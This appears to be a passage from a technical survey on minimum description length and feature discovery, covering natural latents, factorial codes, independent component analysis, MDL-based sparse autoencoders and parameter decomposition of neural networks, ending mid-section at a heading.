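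The same idea can determine the direction of arrows that ordinary independence tests and score-equivalent scores cannot. Suppose a fair coin flip X shifts the mean of a measurement Y up or down by λ from a midpoint μ, and Y has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the arrow runs from X to Y, we describe the coin and then state μ, λ and σ once. If it runs from Y to X, the distribution of Y already requires all three numbers, and the probability of X given Y requires μ and λ/σ² again. Janzing and Schölkopf reject this second direction because the two parts of the description share information. Their inference assumes that causes and mechanisms arise independently in nature.

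### Shared information that cannot be extracted

When two pieces of a random string overlap, the information they share is the overlap, and we can copy it from either piece. But two strings can also share information that no third string contains. Gács and Körner found this for random variables, and *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (Shen, 2011) credits Andrej Muchnik with the result for strings.

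Shen's example is a random point and a random line through it, in a plane over a finite field whose elements are n-bit numbers. The point takes about 2n bits to describe, and so does the line. Describing both takes about 3n bits, because picking a line through a known point takes only n more. Their mutual information is therefore about n bits.

Suppose the point and the line each determined an n-bit string containing this shared information. The string would sort the 2^(2n) points into 2^n classes of 2^n points each, and sort the lines in the same way. Typical points would lie only on lines in the matching class, so each class would need about 2^(2n) pairs of a point and a line through it. But two points have only one line in common, which limits M points and M lines to about M√M such pairs, or 2^(1.5n) per class. That is too few, so no such string exists. In fact, any string that is easy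 to compute from the point alone and also from the line alone contains almost no information.

This rules out a natural latent for the point and line. In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, Wentworth and Lorell define natural latents for strings by two conditions on code length. Mediation requires that the latent and a separate remainder for each string together form a shortest description of all the strings. Redundancy requires that the latent and one remainder form a shortest description of each string alone. Any two latents that meet both conditions can be computed from each other by a short program. The overlap between two pieces of a random string meets both conditions, but Wentworth and Lorell say that most sets of strings have no natural latent.

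They use the theorem to explain how a customer can point at an unfamiliar drink and get another of the same kind. Suppose the drinks fall into groups that share no information with one another, and each group has a natural latent. The customer and the bartender can each find the groups by linking every pair of drinks that share information, so they arrive at the same categories. The example assumes that the customer and the bartender have already divided the world into the same individual drinks.

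Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, uses a weaker test that requires only that each part of an agent's experience be recoverable from all the others together. Three strings pass this test if the third is the XOR of the first two, even though they have no natural latent. Because the test is easy to pass, Hu also measures excess information, the extra bits needed to describe the parts separately rather than as a whole. Low excess is a form of independence, but it doesn't identify a unique set of concepts. For example, a random string has no excess whether we split it into left and right halves or into odd and even positions.

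### Condensing a string

Condensation, which scores latents on every question about the data, also has a version for strings. Gillen's *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a top program that uses a list of other strings to print a set of observations, each labeled with its location. To score a question about some of the observations, we delete as many strings as possible while the program still prints those observations correctly, then add up the lengths of what is left.

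Gillen's first example is an image of two red squares on a black background. Ideally, one string describes what a red square is, two more describe the individual squares, another gives the background color, and the top program combines them. Printing a whole square requires the top program, the general description and the string for that square. Their total length should be close to the minimum needed to print the square. Printing a single red pixel requires the same three strings, so its score is poor. Printing all the pixels requires every string, and their total length is again close to that of the shortest description of the image. Gillen guesses these scores rather than calculating them.

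The second example is a random string of 1,000 bits, 70% of them ones. The top program should record the 70%, and each bit should have its own string. But as with the coin that almost always lands heads, each string takes at least one bit, so the 1,000 strings take at least 1,000 bits, compared with 886 for the best description. Recording the 70% saves nothing if every bit has its own string, so we could drop it. We could also store the bits in groups of 100, which takes about 88 bits per group, but then someone who wants to know one bit has to read all 88.

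In the repair, which Gillen credits to Eisenstat, the top latent assigns probabilities to the other latents, and each of those counts as −log₂ of its probability in bits, whatever its actual length. A one then counts as 0.51 bits and a zero as 1.74, so the total is 881 bits plus the length of the top latent, and every bit keeps its own entry. Demski's alphabet of unequal symbols uses the same kind of measure. Gillen still often prefers the simpler version, because most useful concepts are larger than one bit.

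Later work replaces the scores with a string version of almost perfect condensation. The version for random variables matches Alice's latents one to one with Bob's. In the string version, short programs should convert each of Alice's latents into Bob's matching latent and back. The proofs written out so far cover two particular arrangements of latents. Their error bounds grow with each step needed to isolate a latent, possibly by a logarithmic term each time, so the guarantee is useful only for latents much larger than a few bits.

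## Does coding features separately make them independent of each other?

A model with several latents can have two kinds of independence, which are easy to confuse. Mediation means that the observables are independent of one another given the latents. Researchers who look for features in images or neural networks often want the latents themselves to be independent.

Independence of the observables given the latents doesn't imply that the latents are independent of each other, or vice versa. Four test scores can be independent given two abilities that have a correlation of 0.5. A single latent has no other latent to depend on, but the observables can still depend on each other given that latent. If the second token repeats the first token's word 90% of the time, for example, the topic leaves 0.53 bits of dependence between the two tokens unexplained.

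Both conditions affect the length of a code. Suppose the latent L consists of features L1, ..., Lm. The sender encodes each feature separately, then each observable separately given all the features. Encoding the features separately takes Σ H(Lj) bits, which exceeds H(L) by their total correlation TC(L). The earlier identity for sending a latent therefore gains one term:

Σ H(Lj) + Σ H(Xi|L) = H(X) + H(L|X) + TC(X|L) + TC(L)

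Mediation makes TC(X|L) zero, as before, and independence among the features makes TC(L) zero. If the two abilities are normally distributed, their TC(L) is 0.21 bits.

### Minimum entropy codes

A code is reversible if we can compute the features from the observables and the observables from the features. The features then leave no uncertainty about the observables, so mediation holds trivially, and the identity shrinks to

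Σ H(Lj) = H(X) + TC(L)

Every reversible code has the same joint entropy, H(X), so the one with the smallest sum of separate feature entropies also has the least dependence among its features. If the features are exactly independent, the code is called factorial.

The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed such codes as a goal for the brain. To learn whether an event predicts food, an animal has to know how often the event happens overall. Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989) point out in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes* that if the features in the animal's code are independent, it can work out the probability of any combination of them from their individual probabilities.

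The two noisy tokens have a factorial code. Encoding them separately takes 2 bits, but we can replace the second token with a feature that records whether the tokens disagree. Disagreements are equally common after animal and tool tokens, so this feature is independent of the first token. Its entropy is 0.469 bits, which reduces the total to 1.469 bits, the joint entropy of the tokens. We could also keep the second token and replace the first. Each code contains a copy of one token but not the topic, which isn't a function of the tokens.

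With n yes-or-no observables, there are (2ⁿ)! reversible codes into n yes-or-no features. *Generalized Independent Component Analysis Over Finite Alphabets* (Painsky, Rosset and Feder, 2015) shows that if one of these codes is factorial, we can find it in about n × 2ⁿ steps by sorting the probabilities of the possible observations. For the noisy tokens, the sorted probabilities are 0.05, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.45. The first two give one feature's probability, 0.05/(0.05 + 0.05) = 0.5, and the first and third give the other's, 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45) = 0.1. The method needs accurate probabilities, so it can fail on sample frequencies. If no code is factorial, finding the best one is NP-hard.

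Barlow and colleagues also proved that using more output features can sometimes lower the total entropy. Suppose three rare events each happen 1% of the time and never together. Two yes-or-no features are enough to tell them apart, with a total entropy of 0.283 bits. Giving each event its own feature lowers the total to 0.242 bits, which is almost exactly the joint entropy. The second code is sparse, meaning few of its features are active at once.

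### Sparse coding

Sparse coding represents data as a sum of a few patterns from a larger collection. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, applied it to small patches of photographs. They described each patch x as a sum of patterns φj with weights aj, and minimized the squared error plus a penalty S on every weight. For a suitable choice of units, this is a code length:

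−log p(x, a) = |x − Σ aj φj|² / 2σ² + Σ S(aj) + constant

The first term is the description length of the remaining error, if the error is Gaussian noise with variance σ². The second is the description length of the weights under a prior that treats them as independent, with S(aj) = −log p(aj) up to a constant. One of their penalties, log(1 + a²), corresponds to a Cauchy distribution, which peaks at zero and allows occasional large values.

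The program learned 192 patterns, most of them small edges at particular positions and angles, like those that excite simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals. Training reduced the average entropy of a weight from 4.6 to 4.0 bits.

In *Learning Sparse Image Codes using a Wavelet Pyramid Architecture*, Olshausen, Sallee and Lewicki explicitly minimize the description length of images. The exact calculation averages over all possible weights, but they use only the most probable ones. This approximation makes it possible to lower the penalty on the weights just by making the patterns larger and the weights smaller, so they rescale the patterns after every step to prevent this.

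A prior that treats the weights as independent doesn't make them independent. If they are dependent, the code wastes bits, and training can reduce the waste only as far as the available patterns allow.

### Rotated factors

Whether independence identifies the original factors depends on their distribution and on how the observables combine them. If verbal and arithmetical ability are independent and normally distributed with unit variance, then so are their sum and difference, each divided by √2. The same is true after any other rotation, because the joint density depends only on the distance from the center:

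p(s) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−½|s|²)

The sum of the separate entropies is the same for every rotation, and the total correlation is always zero, so we can't use description length or independence to identify which axes are the original abilities.

Other distributions lack this symmetry. Two independent fair coins that each equal +1 or −1 have an entropy of 1 bit each. Their sum is −2, 0 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so it has an entropy of 1.5 bits, as does their difference. Encoding the sum and difference separately therefore takes 3 bits, instead of 2 for the coins. The extra bit is the total correlation between the sum and difference, which are dependent because exactly one of them is always zero.

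*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defines independent component analysis (ICA) as finding a linear transformation that minimizes the dependence between its outputs. Principal component analysis only removes correlations, which leaves the rotation undetermined. ICA can determine the rotation because a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, and a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance. Mixing independent variables therefore tends to raise the separate entropies of the outputs.

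*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a short proof that independence recovers non-Gaussian factors with smooth densities. After removing all correlations, we can write the observables as x = As, where s contains the factors and A is a rotation, possibly with reflections. If the observables are independent of one another, log p(x) is a sum of functions of one observable each, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal. That matrix equals A D Aᵀ, where D is a diagonal matrix containing the second derivative of each factor's log density.

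For Gaussian factors, all the entries of D equal −1, so every rotation satisfies the condition. For non-Gaussian factors, the entries vary from point to point, and we can choose a point where they all differ. The product is then diagonal only if A reorders the axes or reverses their signs. The proof still works if one factor is Gaussian. The order, sign and scale of the factors remain unknown, but these are only labeling choices.

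The theorem assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent factors, and photographs are not. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, found that ICA removed only about 3% more redundancy from image patches than a random decorrelating transformation. A two-parameter model with no preferred directions also fit the data better than the independent components did. Unless such a model is Gaussian, its components depend on one another under every rotation. ICA still finds edges reliably, but they give only a small advantage in code length.

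### Nonlinear mixtures

If any smooth, reversible mixing is possible, independence no longer identifies the factors, even when they aren't Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, show that there are always infinitely many solutions. A construction that Georges Darmois published in 1952 explains why. For any two continuous observables, define

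z = P(X2 < x2 | X1 = x1)

If X1 is height and X2 is weight, z is a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. Percentiles are spread evenly at every height, so z is independent of height. Height and z together determine weight, so they form a reversible code with independent features. We could also start with weight or any smooth mixture of the two. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, call it "absurd" that any observed variable could count as an independent component. The noisy tokens also had such a code, made up of a copy of one token and a record of disagreements.

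The three noiseless tokens have far more solutions. Their sixteen sequences are equally likely, so any way of labeling them with the sixteen four-bit strings gives four independent features. If we ignore the order of the features and which value is called 1, there are about 54 billion such codes, and all of them take 4 bits. Unequal probabilities can narrow the choice. If 80% of texts were about animals, every factorial code of this kind would have to include the topic as a feature, though the word choices would still be ambiguous. Unequal probabilities don't help with continuous factors, because we can always stretch or squeeze those to have any continuous distribution we like.

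*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version for continuous factors. For any set of two or more independent factors, infinitely many transformations preserve the joint distribution but make every new factor depend on every old one. The data have the same probabilities under the original and transformed factors, so neither fit nor independence can distinguish the two sets. A full description also includes the mixing function, so MDL could select the set with the simpler function, but that choice depends on which functions have short descriptions in the chosen code.

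Locatello and colleagues then tested whether practical methods avoid the problem. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven image datasets, six strengths of each method's penalty and 50 random seeds. The datasets had known factors, such as an object's shape and position. How well a model separated these factors seemed to depend more on the random seed and the penalty strength than on the method. The researchers also found no way to pick out the good models without labels. The theorem applies to arbitrary data, so a method could still succeed if its assumptions happened to match the dataset, but these methods didn't do so reliably.

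Several kinds of extra information can make the factors identifiable:

- **Time.** If each factor's past affects its future, we can require factors to be independent of one another's earlier values as well as their current ones. Darmois's construction guarantees independence only at a single moment.
- **An auxiliary variable.** This is an observed variable that changes the factors' distributions, such as the country where researchers collected the data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) also mentions class labels and experimental conditions. The factors must be independent within each country, so every additional country adds constraints, provided that the distributions differ enough.
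- **Restrictions on the mixing.** *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) shows that limits on the mixing process can be enough without an auxiliary variable.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner train a classifier to distinguish real pairs of data and auxiliary values from pairs with randomized auxiliary values. Even with this auxiliary information, we usually recover each factor only up to a transformation of its own scale. In the simplest models that use changes in variance, we recover only the square of each factor, according to Hyvärinen and colleagues.

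An auxiliary variable also changes the independence condition. The factors must be independent given its value, but they can be dependent in the data as a whole.

### Animals and birds

Some concepts are dependent because of what they mean. Every bird is an animal, so "bird" can't be independent of "animal" in any collection where some texts mention birds and some mention no animals. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses this pair to compare ways of encoding features.

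Suppose half of all texts are about animals, and half of those are about birds. The table shows four codes.

| Features | Average bits per text | Average number of active features |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", with separate codes | 1.81 | 0.75 |
| "Other animal" and "bird", with separate codes | 1.62 | 0.50 |
| "Animal" and an independent version of "bird" | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| "Animal", then "bird" only if the text is about animals | 1.50 | 0.75 |

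The first code wastes 0.31 bits encoding that a text about tools isn't about birds. The second code's features depend less on each other and fewer of them are active, so it scores better under a penalty on the number of active features. But it has no feature for animals in general, because "other animal" is inactive whenever the animal is a bird.

Full independence distorts the concepts further. Two independent yes-or-no features that both vary must produce all four combinations, including a bird that isn't an animal. To keep "animal" and still record which animals are birds, the "bird" feature must also be active in half of the texts that aren't about animals. If a coin flip decides which ones, as in the third code, the feature carries half a bit of noise per text.

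The last code keeps both concepts and has no waste. Once the receiver knows that a text isn't about animals, "bird" takes no bits, so the average length is

H(A) + p(A) × H(B|A = 1) = H(A) + H(B|A) = H(A, B)

where A is "animal" and B is "bird". No code for the two features can have a shorter average length. Condensation's conditioned score works in the same way, by counting only what a narrower latent adds to the broader ones.

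If the texts about tools also divide evenly, into power tools and hand tools, an independent feature needs no coin flips. It can be active for both birds and power tools. Together with "animal", it encodes all four kinds of text in 2 bits. Sending the topic first, followed by "bird" or "power tool", also takes 2 bits. Requiring independence therefore joins two unrelated concepts in one feature, even though both codes have the same description length. If power tools make up only a fifth of the tool texts, the joint feature is no longer independent of the topic, and the code that uses it takes 1.93 bits, compared with 1.86 for the code that sends the topic first.

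Ayonrinde and colleagues want people to be able to understand features separately. Their condition for this, independent additivity, requires the explanation of several features together to be approximately the sum of their separate explanations. Features can meet this condition without being statistically independent. For example, "animal" and "bird" can meet it in a neural network if each adds its own fixed vector to the activations whenever it is active, even though "bird" is never active without "animal".

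## Which features does the shortest description pick out in a neural network?

In the animal and bird example, we knew the concepts and only had to choose a code for them. Nobody knows in advance which concepts a trained network uses, so researchers compare dictionaries of candidate features by how briefly each dictionary describes the network. Researchers can describe either the network's activations or its weights, and this choice affects which features they find.

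### Sparse autoencoders as codes

Ayonrinde and colleagues treat an SAE as a way to send activations to a receiver. The sender first transmits the SAE's decoder, which contains a vector for each feature. This happens only once, so with enough data the decoder's length hardly matters. For every token, the sender then transmits the strengths of the active features, and the receiver multiplies each feature's vector by its strength and adds up the results. The rebuilt activations are never exact, so the sender and receiver also agree on a tolerance for the error. An MDL-SAE is the SAE with the shortest code within that tolerance.

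If L0 features out of a dictionary of D are active on a token, the message takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits

where B is the number of bits for each active feature's strength and log₂ D is the number needed to name the feature. An open-source SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active on each token. With 7 bits for each strength, the message takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376.

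At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature would be active at a time, but naming it would take 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the total as 13,993 bits, which is 7 times 1,999, but their formula adds the two numbers, which gives 2,006. The SAE's code is shorter in either case.

These comparisons are biased in the SAE's favor, because it reconstructs only 93% of the variance in the activations. We know from information theory that sending the activations directly with the same 7% error would take at most 768 × ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1,473 bits per token, if we used the best code and encoded many tokens together. The SAE's 1,405 bits are also an upper limit, so we can't tell from these two numbers which code is shorter.

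Sending the text itself gives a code about 90 times shorter than the SAE's. Activations are a function of the text, so a receiver with a copy of GPT-2 can reproduce them exactly by running the model on the text, which takes at most 15.6 bits per token to send. However, this code explains nothing about the activations.

Description length is therefore useful here only for comparing codes whose features people can understand separately, which is why Ayonrinde and colleagues also require independent additivity. A dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs, too many for anyone to study how the members of each pair interact. The condition also makes the total description length the sum of the features' separate lengths. Using GPT-2 itself as the decoder violates this condition, because the effect of each token depends on the others. When the condition holds, the search for the shortest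 code resembles Barlow's search for a minimum entropy code, except that the shortest code can have some error.

### Strokes and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different dictionary sizes, compared those with the same error on new images, and rounded each feature's strength to about 5 bits. In the small dictionaries, many features had to be active at once, and most were fragments that could belong to almost any digit. In the largest dictionaries, few features were active, but each took more bits to identify, and the features looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest code, and its features resembled pen strokes, each of which could be part of several digits.

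This result is encouraging because strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting. But it comes from one simple dataset, the researchers judged the features by eye, and a different tolerance could favor a different dictionary. Bricken and colleagues had reported a related effect in artificial data in 2023. As they varied the dictionary size, the entropy changed direction at sizes that matched the true number of features.

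Ordinary SAE training has no such stopping point. It rewards a low number of active features, and a larger dictionary can keep reducing that number until each input has its own feature. Description length limits this growth only weakly, because doubling the dictionary adds just one bit per active feature. Doubling the GPT-2 SAE's dictionary to 50,000 features would shorten the code if it reduced the average number of active features from 65 to 62.

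### Rain, wind and storms

As dictionaries grow, features split into more specific ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Larger SAEs replace it with separate features for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. Some splits add a useful distinction, but others produce dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts.

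Ayonrinde and colleagues analyze the simplest case, in which two features are each either on or off. Suppose the features are "rain" and "wind", and each appears in 10% of texts. An SAE can use these two features and add their vectors when both appear. It can instead use three features that are never active together: "only rain", "only wind" and "both". Both dictionaries rebuild the activations equally well.

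The three-feature dictionary always has fewer active features on average, so a penalty on that number favors splitting. If rain and wind are independent, they appear together in 1% of texts, and splitting lowers the average from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the description length from 0.938 bits to 0.954. If they appear together in 8% of texts, splitting lowers the average to 0.12 and the description length to 0.685 bits. Splitting starts to shorten the description when rain and wind appear together in about 2.5% of texts.

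A criterion based on conditional independence gives a different result in the 8% case. It picks out a variable that makes rain and wind independent once its value is known, which can be a common cause such as a storm. Suppose that 12.5% of texts describe a storm, that each of these mentions rain with probability 0.8 and wind with probability 0.8, independently, and that no other text mentions either. The probabilities are then exactly the same as before, since both words appear in 0.125 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 8% of texts and each appears alone in 2%.

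| Features | Bits if rain and wind are independent | Bits if both appear in 8% of texts |
|---|---|---|
| "Rain" and "wind" | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| "Only rain", "only wind" and "both" | 0.954 | 0.685 |
| "Storm", then "rain" and "wind" if there is a storm | not needed | 0.724 |
| *Joint entropy (the minimum)* | 0.938 | 0.680 |

Splitting therefore gives a code 0.039 bits shorter than using the storm feature. "Both" is also a different concept from "storm", because 36% of storm texts omit rain, wind or both. The storm code is longer because a text that mentions neither might still describe a storm, and the sender has to specify whether it does. With bits-back coding, the sender recovers those bits, and the storm code shrinks to the minimum of 0.680 bits. The choice between a split feature and a common cause can therefore depend on whether bits-back coding is used.

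In any case, training wouldn't push an ordinary SAE to learn a storm feature. The activations in this example contain only the vectors for rain and wind, so the storm has no direction of its own, and adding a feature for it wouldn't improve the reconstruction.

Splitting also reveals little about how the network itself organizes its concepts. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, methods that describe data as sparse sums unavoidably split hierarchical concepts. So a split base64 feature isn't evidence that the network lacks a general concept of base64.

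### Changing what counts toward the length

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) changes the code itself, using small subspaces, called blocks, as features in networks that process images. The code consists of the names of the active blocks, the coordinates within each block, the remaining error, and the dictionary. The names take the most bits, and using blocks reduces how many are needed. For a concept that varies in three dimensions, an SAE with 30,000 features needs three names of 14.9 bits each, while a dictionary of 10,000 three-dimensional blocks needs one name of 13.3 bits. The description was shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions, and the best block size fell as the dictionary grew.

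This is evidence that some visual concepts don't fit on a single line in activation space. It also means the number of features MDL finds depends on what we allow a feature to be, so a concept that takes up three features in one dictionary can take up one in another.

The formula for MDL-SAEs leaves out the length of the dictionary's description. This is reasonable for a very large dataset, but it means that rarely used features add almost nothing to the total length. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty on each feature's largest activation in the data, so every feature that is used at all adds to the total. With the usual terms for error and sparsity, the objective has three code lengths, for the error, the active features and the dictionary. The paper also interprets the objective as Bayesian model selection under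 a prior on which features are in use. Under this objective, a feature for "both" would have to save more bits on individual texts than its dictionary entry adds.

### Do different dictionaries contain the same features?

If SAEs found a network's true features, training should find the same ones from any random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing each feature in one SAE with a feature in another. They counted a pair as shared if the two features' vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

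Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of features without a match. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched features were still easy to interpret. For example, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but the closest feature in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

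Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features between runs, but very small ones can be quite consistent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a 15-feature SAE five times and found that 93.3% of the features matched between runs. Dictionary size also affects which features appear. Leask and others (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, argued for this reason that SAE features are not canonical units of analysis.

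In their own study of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that stability depends on the type of SAE. They called a feature unstable if it recurred in at most 5% of other runs. In an SAE that penalizes the total strength of its features, 0.3% were unstable, compared with 9.8% in one that keeps the 64 strongest features on each token. But the more stable SAE rebuilt less of the variance, 83% compared with 89%. More training reduced the share of unstable features at first and then stopped helping, with about 8% still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

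Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the instability in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Nearly every SAE found the other 80, but the features learned in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The plane itself varied far less between SAEs than the directions within it, which we can rotate into each other as we can verbal and arithmetical ability. The experiment shows that this mechanism is enough to cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real networks.

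A convincing label doesn't show that a feature is real. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many of the resulting features scored high on an automated interpretability test, but most did not recur in other runs.

MDL doesn't resolve the disagreement between runs. The MDL-SAE formula assigns the same code length to any two dictionaries with the same size, precision and number of active features, whatever those features are. If their errors are also equal, the formula ranks them equally. More exact code lengths, based on each feature's entropy, could differ slightly, but none of these studies tested whether choosing the dictionary with the shortest code length makes the features more consistent across runs.

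Dictionaries with equal squared error can also preserve different information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, constructs two equally sparse reconstructions with the same squared error, each of which preserves a quantity that the other distorts. On GPT-2, Deshpande trained SAEs to preserve the predictions that simple linear models can make from the activations. This reduced the distortion of those predictions by about 11% without increasing the squared error. In the one pair of SAEs tested on Pythia, it didn't make individual features better at detecting known concepts. So "the shortest code within a given error" also depends on how we measure error.

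### Describing the weights instead

An SAE can reconstruct a network's activations without containing the mechanisms that computed them. Parameter decomposition looks for those mechanisms in the network's weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) observe that describing every neuron would be accurate but unnecessarily long. They want a shorter list of mechanisms, only a few of which are needed for any given input.

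For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Braun and colleagues represent such a mechanism as a component, which has a value for every weight in the network. If the text has nothing to do with the sky, we should be able to remove this component without changing the output.

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains the components with three losses. The faithfulness loss makes the components add up to the network's weights, which keeps the description tied to this network but doesn't shorten it. The minimality loss shortens the list of components needed for each input. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, keeps only the largest contributors, and trains them to reproduce the output on their own.

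The simplicity loss shortens the description of the components themselves by lowering the rank of their weight matrices. A rank-one matrix is the product of one column and one row, so a 768-by-3,072 matrix of rank one takes 3,840 numbers to describe, compared with 2.4 million for an arbitrary matrix of that size. Without this loss, the whole network could count as a single component, and the list for each input would have one entry.

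Braun and colleagues tested the method on three small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network compressed many inputs into fewer dimensions, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread its functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three, with small errors. It required too much computation for larger networks, partly because every component was as large as the network.

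### Removing parts at random

Stochastic parameter decomposition, a successor from later in 2025, uses smaller parts called subcomponents, each a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, explain how the method identifies which subcomponents are needed for a given input. An additional network assigns each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1. During training, the program multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and checks whether the output stays the same. A subcomponent therefore stays fully on if its importance is 1 and can take any strength from fully off to fully on if its importance is 0. The minimality loss lowers the importances as far as possible while preserving the output.

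Christensen and Smith applied the method to a small transformer that had learned to find an earlier marker in a sequence and repeat the token after it. This takes two steps of attention, with three weight matrices in each. Five of the six matrices needed a single subcomponent. The sixth needed 11, probably because it had to carry the identity of one of 128 possible tokens.

They also decomposed GPT-2 using just two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing the few that were specific to one athlete made GPT-2 much less likely to name that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other sentence.

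With so few examples, training can also create a new, smaller circuit in the unused subcomponents, which would give a shorter description of a computation that GPT-2 doesn't perform. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith replaced random subsets of GPT-2's layers with their decomposed versions, so that each decomposed layer had to work alongside the original layers.

### Searching for the worst removals

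Random removals can miss rare combinations that change the output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore add an optimizer that searches for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant subcomponents. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition and apply it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed. On average, 205 were important at each position in a text.

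Many subcomponents have recognizable roles. In one attention layer, one subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and another to words that often come before them, such as "there" in "there is". Most attention subcomponents are spread over several attention heads, the units into which designers divide an attention layer, so a description based on heads would have missed them.

The method also has a frequency loss, which depends on how often each subcomponent is important. Suppose a single rank-one matrix contains two unrelated circuits, each used on a quarter of tokens, with no overlap. Separating them into two subcomponents doesn't change the average number of important subcomponents, so the minimality loss doesn't favor it. The frequency loss adds a penalty for each use of a subcomponent, equal to about log₂ of that subcomponent's total number of uses. Separating the circuits halves this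 total for each one, which reduces the penalty by about 1 bit per use.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify this loss by the precision needed to store each subcomponent. A rounding error in the weights can affect the output every time the network uses them, so frequently used weights need more bits. If the output error grows with the square of the rounding error, a weight used n times needs about ½ log₂ n bits, plus a constant. BIC's penalty for each parameter grows with the sample size in the same way.

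The resulting description leaves out a good deal. The original model has a next-token prediction loss of 2.71, compared with 2.72 for all the subcomponents together and 2.94 with only the important ones switched on. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The decomposition is also vulnerable to a longer search for damaging removals. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 40 after 320 steps.

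Resisting every such removal would also be undesirable. Networks can contain many inactive circuits whose small effects normally cancel out. An optimizer could remove every circuit that pushes the output one way and keep those that push it the other. Preventing this would mean listing nearly every circuit for every input. Bushnaq and colleagues accept a slightly less faithful description because it is much shorter.

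### The same number of parts, but not the same parts

Requiring the output to stay the same when any combination of unimportant components is removed also discourages splitting. Suppose a network processes rain and wind with separate weights, and we add a third component, containing both sets of weights, for texts that mention both. On such a text, only the third component would count as important, so the program could leave the other two on or off. If it left them on, the three components together would have twice the correct effect. The three-feature dictionary that gave the shortest code for the activations therefore fails this requirement, even if rain and wind usually appear together.

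The same argument rules out a more extreme case, in which every input has its own made-up component that reproduces the right output. Each input's description would contain only one component, but the full set of components would be a lookup table, and switching on the components for other inputs would make the output wrong.

To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original capacity. The number of subcomponents in use (active at least once per million tokens) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For comparison, they trained transcoders, networks that imitate a layer's computation using sparse features. The number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. When they compared a transcoder dictionary of about 4,000 features per layer with one of about 32,000, 57% of the smaller dictionary's features had more than one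 close match in the larger. The corresponding figure for the smallest and largest parameter decompositions was 2.7%.

This is good evidence against splitting, although it comes mainly from one small language model. It doesn't show that each run finds the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with five random seeds and measured the cosine similarity between each subcomponent and its closest match in another run. The average was only 0.28 for whole rank-one matrices, compared with 0.01 before training, and about 0.5 for the columns and rows that make up those matrices. Transcoders trained to reproduce the output, as the parameter decomposition was, scored slightly lower than the columns and rows, averaging 0.35 to 0.44. Those trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's activations, scored higher, averaging 0.61 to 0.81.

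Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, the number of parts could be a property of the network even though the choice of parts is partly arbitrary. Their data fit this explanation, but the low agreement could also come from training that stops before it reaches the best decomposition.

### Grouping the parts by description length

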